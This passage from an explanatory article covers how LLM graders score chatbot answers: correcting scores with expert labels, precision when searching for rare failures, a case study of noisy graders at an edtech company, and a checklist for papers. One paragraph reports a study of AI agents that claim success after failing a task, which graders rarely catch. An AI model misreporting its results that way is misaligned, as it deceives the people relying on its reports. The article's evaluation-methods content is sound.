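The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the mistake much larger. PPI++ with separate labels put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. This happened because the grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, passing the right ones only 9 percentage points more often, compared with 38 for Qwen. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies every error.

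Fiedler recommends calculating the gap for each model before correcting any scores, and making weaker claims when the gap is small or differs between models. But similar gaps don't guarantee a good result. On mathematics questions, the gaps weren't significantly different and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

Correcting for a new grader takes less work than correcting for a new chatbot, because the developer can run the new grader on the answers that the experts have already scored and calculate a new correction with no extra expert work.

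### Looking for rare failures

People also use graders to search large numbers of conversations for serious mistakes. For this use, precision (the share of flagged answers that really are bad) matters most.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and the grader flags 95% of dangerous answers and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 answers, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so its precision is 8.7%. It still agrees with the pharmacists on 99% of answers, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree on 99.9%. Google likewise warns in its guidance that a lenient grader looks accurate when most items are good, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

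*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 graders used at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each grader checks for one kind of failure, such as flattery or a false claim. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the graders had reported over six months and confirmed only 6% of them. An upgrade to the grader model once lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate to find out that the product hadn't changed.

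The team chose the best model for each kind of failure, rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear or pervasive problems counted, and ran most graders several times, reporting a failure only if every run flagged it. After these changes, the number of flags on 2,482 invented test cases fell from 4,002 to 88 and the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

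The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The team checked the 4,002 earlier flags partly with fixed rules and all 88 later ones by hand, so the first check may have missed some real failures. They also adjusted the graders on the same cases they used to measure the result.

Requiring every run to find the failure means that more bad answers are missed. If a grader catches a bad answer 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it catches the answer three times in a row only 73% of the time. In practice, one model's runs tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the requirement should miss fewer bad answers than this, but also remove fewer false alarms. MagicSchool puts cases where the runs disagree in a separate list, and uses other systems to protect students in real time.

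To check that the stricter rules didn't hide serious failures, the team wrote 570 cases with obvious serious failures, and the graders caught them all. One grader was tested on only 12 of these cases, so its true catch rate could be as low as 73.5%. The test also doesn't show how many moderate failures the graders miss.

That number can be large. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines AI agents that report success after failing at a task. When the strongest grader could flag only 10% of the agents' runs, it found 13% of these false successes, hardly better than picking runs at random. A simple classifier trained for this purpose found 72%, although half of its flags were false alarms.

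A developer can estimate how many failures a grader misses by having experts read a random sample of the answers it didn't flag. If the experts find no failures in n answers, the true failure rate among unflagged answers could still be about 3/n. For example, if they read 300 answers and find no failures, the rate could still be about 1%, or 1,000 missed failures in 100,000 unflagged answers.

### What to check in a paper that reports grader scores

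- **The grader.** The paper should give the exact model version, the full prompt and the rubric, and state whether the grader saw a reference answer or source text.
- **The experts.** Look for their qualifications, how many scored each item, and how far they agreed, since their disagreement sets the agreement ceiling.
- **The items.** They should resemble the responses that the conclusions are about. Check whether the researchers used the same items to improve the prompt, or dropped those on which experts disagreed.
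- **The agreement figure.** The paper should name the statistic, say which scores went into it, and give a confidence interval. Agreement between repeated runs of the grader is no substitute for agreement with people.
- **Leniency.** The average grader score and the average expert score for the same items should appear side by side. If there is a pass mark, the paper should count wrong passes and wrong fails separately.
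- **Knowledge.** For factual questions, look for separate results on questions that the grader couldn't answer itself, as in the answer-first test.
- **Authorship.** Check whether the grader, or a model from the same family, wrote any of the responses.
- **Correction.** The paper should say whether its results are raw or corrected, and whether experts scored responses from every system it compares. The confidence intervals should include the uncertainty from the expert scores.
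- **Rare failures.** Look for precision and for a check of unflagged responses.

Few papers will meet every point, and which points matter most depends on what the paper claims.

### Spot checks after launch

A grader that was good enough at launch may not stay that way, because patients ask new questions, the developer changes the chatbot, and the provider updates the grader. Regrading a fixed set of expert-scored answers won't show whether the grader does badly on new kinds of answers, so experts also need to score a fresh random sample of answers regularly.

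The size of that sample determines how small a change it can detect. In the example with the average of 4.1, the difference between grader and pharmacist had a standard deviation of 0.7, and the original estimate of 0.8 came from 100 answers. If pharmacists score 50 new answers each month, the standard error of the change in leniency is √(0.49/100 + 0.49/50) = 0.12. A single month's check can therefore distinguish a change from chance only if the change is larger than about 0.24 points, or two standard errors. Pooling four months of checks lowers this threshold to about 0.17 points, but a sudden change then takes longer to notice.
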